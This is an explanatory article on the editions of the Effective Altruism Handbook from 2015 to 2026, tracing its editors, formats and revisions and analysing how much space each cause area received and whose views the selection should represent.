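# The Effective Altruism Handbook: its editions since 2015 and how they presented the movement

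## What the Handbook is and how its editions came about

The *Effective Altruism Handbook* is a free collection of essays, talks and exercises that introduces newcomers to effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and acting on the answers. The term also refers to the movement around this project. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which has its roots in Oxford, publishes the Handbook. CEA also supports local EA groups, organises the EA Global conferences and runs the EA Forum, a discussion site. The forum opened in 2014 and moved to new software in 2018, according to its entry *Effective Altruism Forum*. The Handbook has appeared there as a set of web pages since 2020.

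Members of the movement use "cause area" to mean a broad problem to work on, and "cause prioritisation" to mean deciding which areas deserve the most money and work. The most familiar area is global health and poverty. Around 700 million people live in poverty, according to *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, and policy reform, cash transfers and health services can all help them. Work on animal welfare focuses on animals in factory farms. These two areas make up most of what members call near-term causes, which help people or animals alive now or soon. Other members work on existential risks, which are risks that humanity will be destroyed or permanently lose its potential. The Handbook's two main examples are a human-made pandemic worse than COVID-19 and a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

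Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks today. Since far more people may live in the future than live now, longtermists have a strong reason to put existential risk first. But someone who gives no special weight to future generations can still fear a pandemic that would kill people alive today. The Handbook treats longtermism as one reason to work on reducing existential risk, but not the only one.

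CEA has numbered four editions of the Handbook and has revised the fourth at least twice without giving it a new number.

| Version | Date | Editors | Form | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 edition (first) | 2015 | Ryan Carey | E-book of essays | People who want to do good effectively and don't know where to start reading |
| 2018 edition (second) | 2 May 2018; new contents 23 May | Max Dalton, Stefan Schubert | PDF and e-reader files; essays and adapted talks | Newcomers, with some fresh material for members |
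| 2020–21 edition (third), first instalment | 28 May 2020 | Aaron Gertler | Forum posts on motivation | People newer to the movement |
| 2020–21 edition (third), complete | By August 2021; updated May 2022 | Gertler and other CEA staff | Eight series of Forum posts, built from a course | Beginners, as with a first college textbook |
| 2022 edition (fourth) | 22 August 2022 | Dalton, Jesse Rothman, Lizka Vaintrob | Forum posts that are also the course text | Course participants and independent readers |
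| 2023–24 revision | Call for input 30 August 2023; outcome note 5 April 2024 | CEA staff | As in 2022 | As in 2022 |
| 2025 revision | New pages 18 February 2025 | CEA staff | As in 2022, plus pages on jobs, giving and events | As in 2022 |

### Two e-books

Carey's *The effective altruism handbook* (2015) was a conventional book, with an editor, a fixed table of contents and an introduction by the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill. Carey collected essays that the movement had produced over roughly the previous five years and arranged them in five parts, on the idea of effective altruism, charity evaluation, career choice, the choice of causes, and the work of seven organisations as described by their leaders. Anyone could download the file, and volunteers began translating it into Polish and French. One essay said that a member had pledged to donate all income above $18,000,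 and an early reader wrote that the figure should be $28,000. Carey could correct the master file, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

Three years later, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) thought the movement had changed enough to need a new collection. In CEA's *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* (2018), Dalton wrote that he and Schubert had compiled essays and adapted conference talks, which volunteers transcribed and copy-edited. He hoped that local groups would share the result with their members, and recommended comparing it with the 2015 book to see the movement's intellectual progress. CEA was content with the quality for an online PDF but decided against a printed version, because it worried that handing out physical copies of something less than "a polished book" could hurt the reputation of effective altruism.

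The second edition was meant for newcomers but turned out to be more advanced. Someone answering questions under *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition* already thought it might work better as "a more advanced introduction" than MacAskill's popular book *Doing Good Better*. Gertler, who edited the next version, later told a reader that CEA had pitched it at "a slightly more advanced audience than was probably ideal". Members also protested at the weight it gave to AI and the long-term future, and CEA changed the selection on 23 May, three weeks after the release, so the name "second edition" covers two different sets of contents.

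### From file to Forum

Gertler wanted a Handbook that would be easier to keep current. In *EA Handbook 3.0*, a call for suggestions that was on the Forum by October 2019, he proposed replacing full articles with excerpts from a much wider range of sources, joined by his own short explanations. He imagined three readers: a friend who asks a member about "their strange charity hobby" and is given the first section in reply; someone who works for a development charity and wants to follow the conversations about other causes at an EA Global conference; and a student who has just come across the university's EA group at an activities fair. He planned to publish everything as Forum posts first, collect comments, and then compile the posts into a single document.

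The first instalment, on what motivates people to take up effective altruism, came out on 28 May 2020. Gertler announced it for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He called the Handbook a "living document" and said CEA might add or remove posts at any time, attach footnotes with newer data, and rewrite his own contributions as readers found weaknesses in them. He asked readers to score the material from 0 to 10 and said further instalments would depend on how well they received this one.

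Editing now took place partly in public. One commenter pressed for several essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality whose work had drawn in many early members. Gertler liked the essays but found it hard to find excerpts without jargon and digressions. He was also reluctant to use one with a strongly atheist slant, because CEA's name on it would lead some readers to think atheism was an important part of EA. The commenter replied that religious readers could cope with it, and that removing everything difficult pushes an introduction towards having no substance. Gertler then invited him to propose an excerpt of at most 400 words, and he did.

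For the rest of the third edition, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked Gertler to turn the curriculum of its Introductory Fellowship into the Handbook, instead of following the plan for excerpts. He made a number of changes, so the two texts were similar but never identical. CEA had adapted the fellowship from reading seminars that university groups at Oxford, Berkeley and elsewhere had been running for newcomers. The course was growing quickly. In its update for the second quarter of 2021, CEA counted 543 people who had started a fellowship, a term that then also covered more advanced courses. This was about half the number of the previous quarter, when most groups begin their fellowships. Fellowships ran for eight to ten weeks, and about 81% of those who had started in the first quarter finished.

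The resulting *Effective Altruism Handbook* had eight parts, from "The Effectiveness Mindset" to "Putting it into Practice", none of which shared the 2020 instalment's title. At least one essay from that instalment, Jai Dhyani's "500 Million, But Not A Single One More", on the eradication of smallpox, reappears in *Part 1*. This part moved well away from the e-book format by combining articles, videos and interactive exercises. It also separated "The Essentials" from "Further Reading", so readers could see for the first time which texts were optional. People who owned *Doing Good Better*, or accepted a free copy from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), could read its introduction and first three chapters, together with Dhyani's essay, instead of the articles. About 150 people had ordered books through the Handbook by the time CEA reported on the third quarter of 2021.

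### From Forum to course

The August 2022 edition combined the Handbook and CEA's suggested curriculum for its online courses and local groups into one "unified" text (Dalton, Rothman and CEA Groups Team, 2022, *Give us feedback on the new version of the Effective Altruism Handbook!*). The work took two months. Dalton and Vaintrob reviewed the old curriculum and gathered comments from group organisers and discussion facilitators. About 15 others then read a draft, including people from all the major cause areas and critics of earlier editions. The new version gave more prominence to general concepts and thinking tools than to particular causes, an early form of the policy that CEA now calls principles-first. Every session included criticism among its optional readings. The seventh session was for readers to work out their own doubts, and the eighth covered next steps.

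A course text, unlike a book, has to fit a weekly meeting. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) estimated that each session's core reading would take one to two hours and the exercise another half hour to an hour. A facilitator leads the discussion with a guide that CEA updated alongside the readings. CEA's *What the program is about* tells participants that the staff had to make many judgement calls and that other people would have drawn up a different curriculum. Groups could also take the readings as an editable document and alter them, so what a newcomer read in a given city may have differed from the official list.

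Commenting on the announcement of the merger, Vaidehi Agarwalla worried that CEA was hearing too much from organisers of university groups, whose tastes might differ from those of ordinary members or older readers. She pointed out that the title was "EA Handbook", not "EA Students Handbook". Rothman accepted the concern about tailoring the text too closely to student organisers and replied that a small group of course participants was already testing it.

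CEA can replace a text on the web without bringing out a new edition, and Dalton and colleagues announced that they would make small and occasionally larger revisions in response to facilitators, participants and others in the movement. This mostly helps readers, since dated statistics can be removed as soon as somebody notices them. But it also makes it harder to find out what the Handbook contained in a particular year, whereas a downloaded copy of the 2015 book stays the same. When a reader asked in 2021 or 2022 about the 2018 edition, which was then still available at its old address in three file formats, Gertler answered that CEA had set up a redirect from that address to the new web version. The index of the third edition survives, marked as out of date, with a footnote linking to the version from before May 2022. CEA gave the complete third edition no launch date as clear as that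 of its first instalment, and the best evidence for when it went online is a Forum comment of 14 August 2021 that links to it.

Removals are harder to trace than additions, because a new post carries a date, but an essay that CEA drops from the reading list normally stays on the Forum with no record that it was once required reading. The single document that Gertler had planned for the third edition did not replace the old files either. Readers kept asking for a PDF or an e-book under both the third and fourth editions, and one assembled a PDF of the third edition and posted it in the comments.

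### Revisions without a number

A year after the fourth edition, CEA asked the movement what it should change in the Handbook. In *Request for public input*, MvK, McCurdy and McGurk (2023) gave the only estimate of how many people used it. Hundreds took part in CEA's online courses each year, others took courses run by local groups, and their "best guess" was that the Handbook had thousands of readers in all. They wanted to update the readings, especially those on AI, which had drawn a lot of public attention over the previous year, but did not plan to fundamentally change how the Handbook represented different causes.

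To prepare the new version, CEA staff interviewed earlier editors and highly rated facilitators, ran an open survey, reviewed participants' feedback and data on reading times, and asked experts for better texts on a few topics. On 5 April 2024 Cian M, writing for CEA, reported that the new version was live and that most of the changes were small. Cian M explained that most people had been "pretty happy with the content", that some of the feedback conflicted, and that the newest material on AI regulation would have gone out of date quickly, but added that another editor might have changed more.

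Some of the edits evened out the weekly reading. Others regrouped ideas, for example by moving the standard EA test for choosing problems, by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, to the second section. CEA also added *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* and a page on global health from the statistics site Our World in Data. It changed the section on criticism because of the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. CEA removed older complaints about free spending in the movement and added readings on naive consequentialism, the habit of judging an act by its immediately foreseeable results and ignoring rules and side effects.

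The main evidence of the 2025 revision is the posts it added. On 18 February 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook* account on the Forum published thirteen pages in under seven hours. Four direct readers to jobs in global health and development, in animal welfare, in AI safety and policy, and in a combined field of biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. Four more deal with giving, including one on donations for animals and one on global catastrophic risks. Two link to profiles of factory farming and pandemics by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The remaining three invite the reader to apply for career advising, attend a conference or find a local group. Earlier versions had kept such advice largely for the final part. The additions fit the strategy CEA had published by that April, which *EA Organization Updates* (2025) summarises as growing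 the community, improving the EA brand and finding a wider range of funders.

As of May 2026 the Handbook had eight chapters and 91 posts, and no later revision is known. The stated reading times total just under eleven hours. Chapters range from 49 to 130 minutes, even though a main purpose of the 2024 edits was to even out the weeks. The course continues as a free eight-week online programme, with in-person groups in some cities. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Intro to effective altruism* advertises a community of more than 3,000 learners from over 50 countries, but it gives no period for that figure, so it cannot be compared with the yearly estimate from 2023.

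## How much space each cause received

An editor can favour a cause by giving it more room, without calling it the most important one. Emphasis here means the share of a reader's attention that an edition directs to a cause. The easiest way to measure it is to count the pieces on each cause. Adding up pages or minutes of reading corrects for length. A third measure separates required texts from optional ones, which course participants can skip. The fourth is the content of each piece, since an article can be written for or against a cause.

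These measures can give different results even for a single week of reading. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, a syllabus for the introductory programme, lists ten required texts for the session on poverty. Six concern poverty and health in poor countries. The other four explain how widely charities differ in cost-effectiveness and how to make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few approximate figures. Poverty accounts for 60% of the required texts but 83% of the reading time (85 of 102 minutes), mostly because the two texts on Fermi estimates take a minute each. Only the optional list, which is much longer, covers psychotherapy as an alternative to cash transfers, bans on dangerous pesticides, and the argument that promoting economic growth does more good than the programmes economists test in randomised trials.

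### The 2015 edition

Going by its table of contents, seven of the 24 chapters in *The Effective Altruism Handbook* are mainly about global poverty. They include Singer's essay on the drowning child, which uses the case of a child in a pond to argue for helping people dying overseas, and two pieces by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for outstanding charities in global health. In the other four, GiveWell, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science describe their work finding such charities or raising money for them. Two chapters are about animals. The two on existential risk are an essay called "Preventing Human Extinction" and a chapter by the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. The remaining thirteen cover general ideas, charity evaluation, careers and the movement itself.

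Some of those thirteen also lean towards poverty. "How Not to Be a 'White in Shining Armor'", for example, is about how GiveWell tries to avoid aid projects that ignore local conditions. Counting such chapters under poverty instead of as general would increase poverty's lead.

Poverty's lead is larger when measured in pages. Poverty fills about 48 of 124 pages (39%), existential risk 10 (8%) and animals 9 (7%), based on the page numbers in the contents and excluding the sheets that divide the parts. But almost half of the poverty pages, about 23, are in one chapter, GiveWell's account of its recommended charities.

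The "Cause Selection" part of the book gives the opposite ranking, with seven pages on extinction, four on animals and two on poverty. In their introduction, Singer and MacAskill also use their strongest language for existential risk, which "might be the most important cause". But they tell readers that the easiest way to start is to donate regularly to a charity GiveWell recommends, and the achievements they list are bed nets, treatments for parasitic worms and cash transfers. The 2015 book includes the case for putting extinction first, but it gives far more space to malaria and worms.

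### The 2018 edition

The 2018 edition originally included three articles on AI, one on global health and one on animal welfare. It also had an article on the long-term future in general, and others on biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and careers in government. A commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement reported on 4 May 2018 that AI accounted for 45.7% of "the entire causes sections" by page count.

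This figure is a share of the material on causes, so AI's share of the whole book was smaller. It is also unclear which pages the member counted. The member wrote of the articles on poverty and animals, "I didn't count toward the page count". This could mean that the member left both articles out of the total, which would inflate AI's share. If including them would add a quarter to the total, for instance, the correct figure would be about 37%. The remark could also mean only that the member did not count the articles' passages about the far future as AI material. The count covers contents that CEA replaced on 23 May.

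The content of the two articles made the imbalance worse. Catherine Low, another member, pointed out that more than half of each article gave reasons not to choose its cause. According to the member who counted the pages, much of that space went to the future of humanity. So some of the pages under poverty and animal welfare argued for a rival cause.

Dalton apologised for how this came across. He explained under CEA's announcement that the articles on poverty, animals and the long-term future were a set, and that each covered the case for the cause, common concerns about it, and reasons someone might not support it. He had wanted to show how many assumptions lie behind any choice of cause. The pieces on AI, biosecurity and government were mostly conference talks and did not follow this plan, so the three AI articles did not have to include objections as the article on the long-term future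 did.

Dalton also considered merging some of the AI material so that AI "dominates the contents page less". This would have reduced the number of pieces, but not necessarily the number of pages. The member who had counted the pieces suggested something similar and thought CEA could easily emphasise AI risk "just as much" in a less jarring way, so at least part of the complaint was about how the emphasis looked.

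### The 2020–21 edition

Gertler later defended the balance of the third edition by sorting its eight parts. He counted the first three, on effectiveness, differences in impact and compassion, as near-term. He counted the parts on longtermism, existential risk and emerging technologies as longtermist, along with the closing part on careers, since most of that part's links led to 80,000 Hours. He called the part on criticisms of effective altruism neutral. He accepted that the required reading covered longtermist topics in more specific detail than global development and animal welfare, but thought this imbalance minor compared with that of the 2018 edition.

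A critic on the Forum rejected the first step, arguing that much of the required reading in the opening parts was not about any cause. "We are in triage every second of every day" is about triage, and "Prospecting for Gold" is about finding good opportunities in general. All the required texts in the three main longtermist parts, such as "The case for reducing existential risk" and "The case for strong longtermism", were about longtermist causes or the worldview behind them.

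Gertler responded by pointing to what the essays discuss. "On Fringe Ideas" is mainly about wild animals, the triage essay ends with global development, and "Radical Empathy" is almost entirely about near-term causes. "Can one person make a difference?" measures the achievements of two doctors and a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, mainly by the lives they saved in their own time. Gertler also said that participants in the two courses he had led spent the first three weeks talking almost exclusively about near-term causes and examples.

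Gertler looked at the examples in the texts, and on that measure the first three parts do belong to near-term causes. The critic looked at what the texts argue for. An essay that uses malaria to illustrate triage does not explain why someone should work on malaria, whereas an essay on catastrophic biological risks argues directly for working on them. On the fourth measure, the critic's argument was stronger. Gertler agreed that the edition had no detailed pieces on subjects like malaria prevention or vitamin supplements, and called this "a real gap".

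CEA's view of the course was also closer to the critic's. Of the seven parts that Gertler assigned to a side, four (57%) were longtermist. In the same discussion, someone replying on CEA's behalf wrote that it aimed to be roughly 70–80% longtermist and that the introductory curriculum was consistent with that. The labels are also open to dispute. Gertler said he had never quite understood why CEA classed pandemic prevention as longtermist, since participants immediately saw its relevance to their own lives.

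### The 2022 edition and the current text

The Centre for Effective Altruism published its own estimate of the fourth edition's content: very roughly 50% on core principles, 30% on longtermism and existential risk, 10% on animal welfare and 10% on global health and wellbeing. By that estimate, longtermism and existential risk made up about 60% of the material on causes, and animal welfare and global health about 20% each.

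Some longtermist texts also became optional. "The Case for Strong Longtermism", which the third edition required, appears in *More to explore on 'What could the future hold? And why care?'*, a list of further reading. Objections to work on existential risk were optional too. In the EA Handbook (2022), *More to explore on 'Our Final Century'* includes both a critical review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a 50-minute paper on how researchers study such risks. The full reading lists therefore contain more argument on both sides than the required texts alone.

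Reading times allow a more exact comparison. The current text, *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, has eight chapters that take 655 minutes in all. Five of them cover causes and take 409 minutes. The two near-term chapters take 197 minutes, with 130 on poverty and 67 on animals. The other three take 212 minutes, with 49 on existential risk, 67 on longtermism and 96 on AI. These three make up 52% of the reading time for the cause chapters and 32% of the whole text, but they take only 15 minutes more than the two near-term chapters.

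CEA's estimates of reading time for the corresponding chapters were quite different when it launched the fourth edition. The chapters on existential risk, longtermism and AI took 306 of 748 minutes, or 41% of the total and 61% of the time for chapters on causes. Poverty took 84 minutes and animals 113.

| Version and measure | Global poverty | Animals | Existential risk, longtermism, AI | General or mixed |
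|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, chapters | 7 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 2015, pages (approximate) | 39% | 7% | 8% | 46% |
| 2018, articles in the original contents | 1 | 1 | At least 5, including 3 on AI | No count |
| 2020–21, parts as Gertler sorted them | 3, shared with animals | Shared with poverty | 4 | 1 |
| 2022, CEA's estimate | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 2022, reading time by chapter | 11% | 15% | 41% | 33% |
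| 2026, reading time by chapter | 20% | 10% | 32% | 38% |

The two rows for 2022 describe the same edition, yet longtermist material makes up 30% in one and 41% in the other, probably because every chapter mixes a cause with general tools. The chapter on existential risk also introduces expected value (the average outcome of a choice, weighted by probability), and the chapter on longtermism teaches forecasting. CEA could count such lessons as principles, but they are included in the chapter totals for the cause.

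Some of the poverty chapter's growth also comes from material that adds nothing about poverty. This includes the test for choosing problems, which CEA moved there in the revision that MvK and colleagues began, and the material on marginal impact, meaning how much good an extra unit of money or work does. Although CEA had planned no fundamental change in the balance of causes, the longtermist share of the cause chapters fell by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2026. The comparison is rough, because the 2022 figures cover only core posts and CEA does not specify what the current figures include.

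### Whether the emphasis peaked in 2018

AI's share of the material on causes peaked in 2018, as far as the different measures can be compared. In 2015 its single chapter took up 3 of the 67 pages that dealt mainly with a cause, or 4%. The count for 2018 was 45.7%. By reading time, AI had 23% of the cause chapters in both 2022 and 2026. The doubt about the 2018 total does not change this order, because AI's share that year would fall to 23% only if the articles on poverty and animals were as long as all the other cause articles put together.

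Longtermist causes as a whole took up 15% of the cause pages in 2015. Their share must have been well above that by 2018, given AI's share and the separate articles on biosecurity and the long-term future, but no full count exists. They then made up 57% of the parts that Gertler assigned to a side, 61% of the reading time in 2022 and 52% in 2026. After 2018, CEA gave up its extreme concentration on AI but still devoted more than half of the cause material to longtermist subjects.

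Judged by number of chapters, AI would appear to have gained space after the third edition. It shared the part on emerging technologies with biological risks in 2020–21 and has had its own chapter since 2022. Nearly all of the recent decline comes from the chapter on existential risk, which shrank from 132 minutes to 49 and is now the shortest in the Handbook.

In the current text CEA makes only a loose claim about timing: transformative AI "may well be developed this century".

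### Whether AI needs more pages

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has defended AI's share of the handbook in much the same way since 2018. Dalton argued then that AI risk was more unusual and easier to misinterpret than global health or animal welfare, so several articles could supply background and nuance. In 2022 CEA's main consideration in dividing the space was explaining every area well, and it gave AI more space than bed nets partly for this reason. Gertler's teaching experience supports the view that AI needs more explanation. His participants needed more explanation and discussion to understand longtermism, and AI in particular, than the causes covered in the first three weeks. Population ethics, which deals with how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, took up most of a week.

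CEA's priorities also influenced how much space each cause received. When a reader of the 2018 edition asked how CEA had chosen the causes, Dalton replied that the selection reflected its best guess that it should focus on improving the long-term future. *CEA's 2018 strategy* described AI as "probably the most significant of the known existential risks". The three articles on AI are consistent with an editor finding the subject hard to explain, but also with thinking it mattered most. Difficulty also doesn't explain why more than half of the article on poverty gave reasons to choose another cause, since the article could have been short if poverty is easy to explain.

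If AI got extra space because newcomers found it strange, its share should have fallen once the subject became familiar. In 2023 MvK and colleagues already wanted the readings to reflect the public's growing awareness of AI. The AI chapter shrank from 115 minutes in 2022 to 96 in 2026, but the rest of the Handbook shrank at about the same rate, so AI kept 15% of the total. This is only weak evidence against the argument, and doesn't refute it, because there was also more to explain about AI by then. Animal welfare is stronger evidence against it, because the idea that a hen's suffering matters morally is also unfamiliar to many newcomers, yet by CEA's estimate for 2022, animals got no more space than global health.

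Readers may not see why one cause got more space than another, even when the reason is good. The member who counted the pages in 2018 thought almost anyone who finished that edition would conclude that the movement considered AI risk the most important thing to work on. The 2022 editors also worried that if they emphasised one area too heavily, people would "read the room" and think, "they're not saying it, but I'm meant to believe X". They admitted that their split still leaned towards longtermism and ran this risk, which they tried to reduce partly by including criticism of each cause and a chapter for readers' own doubts.

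The editors gave this explanation in a Forum post for members, but newcomers get a different one. In a syllabus footnote, the Centre for Effective Altruism tells participants that its staff tried to balance the materials in line with the diversity of views within effective altruism. A participant who accepts this has good reason to treat page counts as a sign of what members believe, which is the inference the editors wanted to avoid. It would help to state in the AI chapter that it is long because the subject is difficult. Readers could then judge whether they had needed the extra half hour, which would also make the claim easier to challenge.

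No one knows how many readers draw this conclusion. Gertler thought the first three parts of the third edition left a strong impression that the movement cares about people and animals alive today, but he acknowledged that he based this view on leading two groups. The critic who disputed his tally found this useful and asked for a more rigorous study of how participants respond to the course.

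## Whom the Handbook should represent

If newcomers take the Handbook's balance of causes as a sign of what members believe, that balance should match the beliefs of some group of members. Editors and critics have disagreed since 2018 about which group.

The member who counted the AI pages that year had a larger complaint, which was that the book gave newcomers a false picture of the movement. In a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s announcement, the member argued that the title *Effective Altruism Handbook* implied that the book represented effective altruism, but CEA had picked the contents by its own view of which causes matter most, which most members did not share. The member accepted that CEA and 80,000 Hours had a right to strong opinions and had worked hard for their central place in the movement, but said CEA now seemed to be using its strength to "dominate the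 conversation" and pass off its own view as the consensus.

One commenter disagreed and congratulated Dalton on a text that was "representative of current EA priorities". Another replied that CEA was "smuggling" the priorities it wanted members to have into a description of their actual priorities.

Dalton hardly disputed that the selection followed CEA's priorities, but he also gave a more mundane explanation. The Handbook had grown out of a series of articles on CEA's introductory website, effectivealtruism.org, so it drew only on material from CEA or its events. He thought he should have looked more widely once it became an e-book. This explains the narrow range of sources, but the website had the same slant. According to CEA's *Mistakes we've made*, the homepage's reading list covered several longtermist causes from late 2017 until early 2021 but left out global poverty. Poverty was then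 the most popular cause in the EA Survey, a recurring voluntary survey in which members state their preferred causes.

### The name on the cover

Some members thought a different title would solve the problem, and the one who counted the pages would have preferred "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism". Dalton replied that keeping the old name changed little because, unless Carey took down the 2015 book, a text selected by CEA would be called the EA Handbook anyway. He thought the new one was better. He promised that the title page and introduction would identify the book as CEA's project, and that the introduction would say others in the movement would have chosen different essays. If revisions satisfied most of the critics, he might call it the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Handbook; otherwise he would rename it. The announcement, which CEA edited on 23 May, now uses the name "CEA's EA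 Handbook".

Keeping the name may have made the problem worse. Someone who knew the 2015 book, which devoted the most space to poverty, could easily conclude from a second edition full of material on AI that members had changed their minds.

Another commenter wanted CEA to keep the title but leave out any conclusions that most members did not share. CEA would argue for those conclusions on the Forum and add them to a later edition if it won people over. CEA often worried about the fidelity of its message, or how accurately ideas spread, and the commenter pointed out that the critics believed they were protecting that fidelity from CEA. Dalton agreed to consult other organisations but did not want a vote. He thought democracy was a bad way to make editorial decisions, and that nobody could say who the "electorate" of effective altruism was.

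By September 2018 the argument had spread beyond the Handbook. The EA Newsletter (2018) reported that CEA had published its thinking on representativeness, partly in response to a post by Joey Savoie. Savoie had described two rules that the movement could apply consistently. Under a permissive rule, anyone could publish an "EA handbook" about a single cause, and readers would share the ones they found accurate. This would be easy to run, but an enthusiast for fair trade could present fair trade as the core of effective altruism. Under a strict rule, anything that looked like a statement for the whole movement would have to give at least 20% of its content to each of existential risk, animals and poverty. CEA estimated that the 2022 edition would just pass the strict rule if only the material on causes counted, but would fail if the whole text did.

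Renaming the book would have been easier for CEA than negotiating its contents. It would also have directly addressed the charge of misrepresentation, since nobody denied CEA's right to publish its own opinions. But a new name only helps readers who understand it, and a student who gets the file from a local group may not know that CEA's priorities differ from anyone else's.

### Members, staff or experts

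The critics relied mainly on the EA Survey for evidence about members. In figures quoted in May 2018, 16% of respondents chose AI as their top cause. Among those who worked full-time for a non-profit, 11% chose AI, 44% poverty and 6% animal welfare. The member who quoted these figures hoped that non-profit staff could stand in for people who do effective altruism as a job. But the member admitted that this reasoning was circular, because deciding who counts as an effective altruist determines much of what effective altruists believe.

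A second commenter objected that working for a non-profit is a poor sign of working full-time in effective altruism. This commenter instead counted the staff of 17 organisations that had posted updates in recent issues of the movement's newsletter, and assigned everyone at each organisation to its main cause. Of the 189 staff, 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% at those focused on global poverty and 12% at those focused on animals. The commenter concluded that if space in the Handbook should follow the attention of full-time workers, 45% for AI "wouldn't be wildly off-kilter".

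That conclusion also depends on the share of far-future staff who worked on AI, which the commenter was "pretty sure" was a majority. AI would reach 45% of the list only if nearly seven in ten of them worked on it. If a bare majority did, AI would make up about a third.

Other members objected to the choice of organisations. Someone who works on poverty to do the most good may well join a government department or a charity like Oxfam, which has no reason to send news to an effective altruism newsletter. The list also left out people who take well-paid jobs to donate, and animal organisations such as the Good Food Institute, which describes itself as founded to apply the principles of effective altruism to the food system. The commenter answered that the list was a quick sample whose errors would not change the overall result.

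The far-future majority is less secure than it appears. The total includes CEA's own 15 staff, though the dispute was about whether CEA's view was typical. It also includes all 21 people at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that the commenter described as only "mostly" focused on the far future. Without these two organisations, the far future still accounts for 58% of the people counted. But adding about 60 people who work on poverty or animals would end the majority on the full list, and the critics had suggested several places to look for them.

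The commenter also doubted that headcounts should decide the matter, and thought the most involved members favoured the far future because they had "better access to the balance of reason". If so, a Handbook that followed them would give readers better advice, but it would not necessarily reflect what most members thought.

Dalton made a related argument in a Forum discussion in May 2022, when he was running CEA. Where CEA had to divide content between causes, he wanted the content to represent the range of expert views on cause prioritisation. His best guess was that 70–80% of expert opinion favoured longtermist work or work on existential risk, though he said the data were not very good. He wanted someone to survey everyone who had spent more than a year thinking about the question with an open mind and proper attention to scale. He had tried a couple of times to commission such a survey,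 without success.

Several people replied that these experts would be a self-selected group. Anyone who spends years comparing causes probably believes that the best cause is hard to identify, and may be drawn to unusual answers. Someone who heard of effective altruism in 2013 and immediately began earning money to give to the global poor would be less likely to appear in the survey. One commenter compared the experts to philosophers of religion, who believe in God more often than other philosophers do, which gives others little reason to become more religious. Hiring adds to the bias, because most paid work on cause prioritisation had been at longtermist institutes. If the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, hired 100 more people who shared its outlook, a poll of experts would shift without any new evidence, which another participant likened to checking the news by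 reading more copies of the same newspaper.

Dalton agreed that the method would be a minefield, but he preferred it to his staff's best guess, because most of them had not studied all the arguments in depth. A survey of all members has a similar weakness, because if CEA's earlier materials attracted longtermists and put off others, as one critic suggested, today's members partly reflect those materials.

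For the 2022 edition, the Centre for Effective Altruism chose to represent a somewhat broader group than experts. It gave some weight to the movement's founders, highly engaged members and specialists in cause prioritisation, and "not too much weight" to the full sample of the EA Survey. It had the impression from "rough research" that each of these groups would on average give more than 60% of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes.

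| Group whose views or work count | Longtermist or far-future causes | AI | Poverty | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents, quoted in 2018 | Not quoted | 16% | Not quoted | Not quoted |
| Non-profit staff in the same survey | Not quoted | 11% | 44% | 6% |
| Staff of 17 organisations, 2018 | 66% | Not counted | 22% | 12% |
| Experts on priorities, Dalton's guess, May 2022 | 70–80% | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
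| Founders, engaged members and experts, CEA's impression, August 2022 | Over 60% | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The rows measure different things. The survey recorded each person's first choice and offered options that the headcount lacked, such as politics and cause prioritisation itself. The headcount recorded where people worked, and CEA's impression in 2022 was of how people would divide money and labour. A member who puts poverty first might still want a large minority of resources to go to AI. The survey figures are also at least eight years old, so they are weak evidence of members' preferences now.

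Still, the choice of group greatly affects how much space each cause gets. An editor who followed the non-profit staff in the survey would give poverty four times as much space as AI, while one who followed Dalton's experts would give most of the space to longtermist causes.

### Apologies, delays and consultation

Dalton apologised on 4 May 2018, two days after the release, and began contacting critics. On 7 May he called the failure to consult more widely beforehand "clearly a mistake". He also put off promoting the new edition in the Forum's "Getting Started" panel until there was broader agreement that it should be there.

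Dalton called the changes CEA made that month the "more minor" ones. He planned to add four more pieces: an 80,000 Hours article on how to compare problems, another on how members can coordinate, the Sentience Institute's summaries of open questions in animal advocacy, and David Roodman's research for GiveWell on whether treating children for parasitic worms benefits them. The last two would have added substance to the Handbook's coverage of near-term causes. He expected the larger edits to take a couple of months. CEA then changed leaders and launched its new Forum. It gave the third edition a lower priority and said it could not commit to a release date.

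A year later, the movement still had no introduction that most people were happy with. Gaensbauer (2019), in *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook*, wrote that many members preferred to recommend MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, though it dated from 2015 and appeared to underrate climate change. In the replies, one person who gave out copies of the book hoped that people would "read past the poverty sections" and wanted a new edition with less on poverty. Michael Chen did not object to the Handbook's emphasis on the far future but preferred *Doing Good Better* because it was better written. Gertler replied that CEA had consulted a few people with expertise in different causes but was unsure when it would release anything.

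Gertler's public call for material, *EA Handbook 3.0*, asked separately for readings on helping people in the near term, helping people in the long term, helping animals, and other causes. One respondent asked for authors of more varied gender, race, age and geography, arguing that a homogeneous movement is prone to bias. Gertler expected that quoting many more authors would help.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) eventually accepted most of the 2018 complaint. In its list of mistakes, CEA says that it presented the second edition as the thinking of the whole movement when the book reflected what some of its own staff believed, and that some members came away feeling CEA dismissed the causes they cared about. It concludes that it should have changed the content or made clear what it represented. CEA says it later consulted more broadly, labelled the second edition more clearly as its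 own project, and took the criticism into account in later versions.

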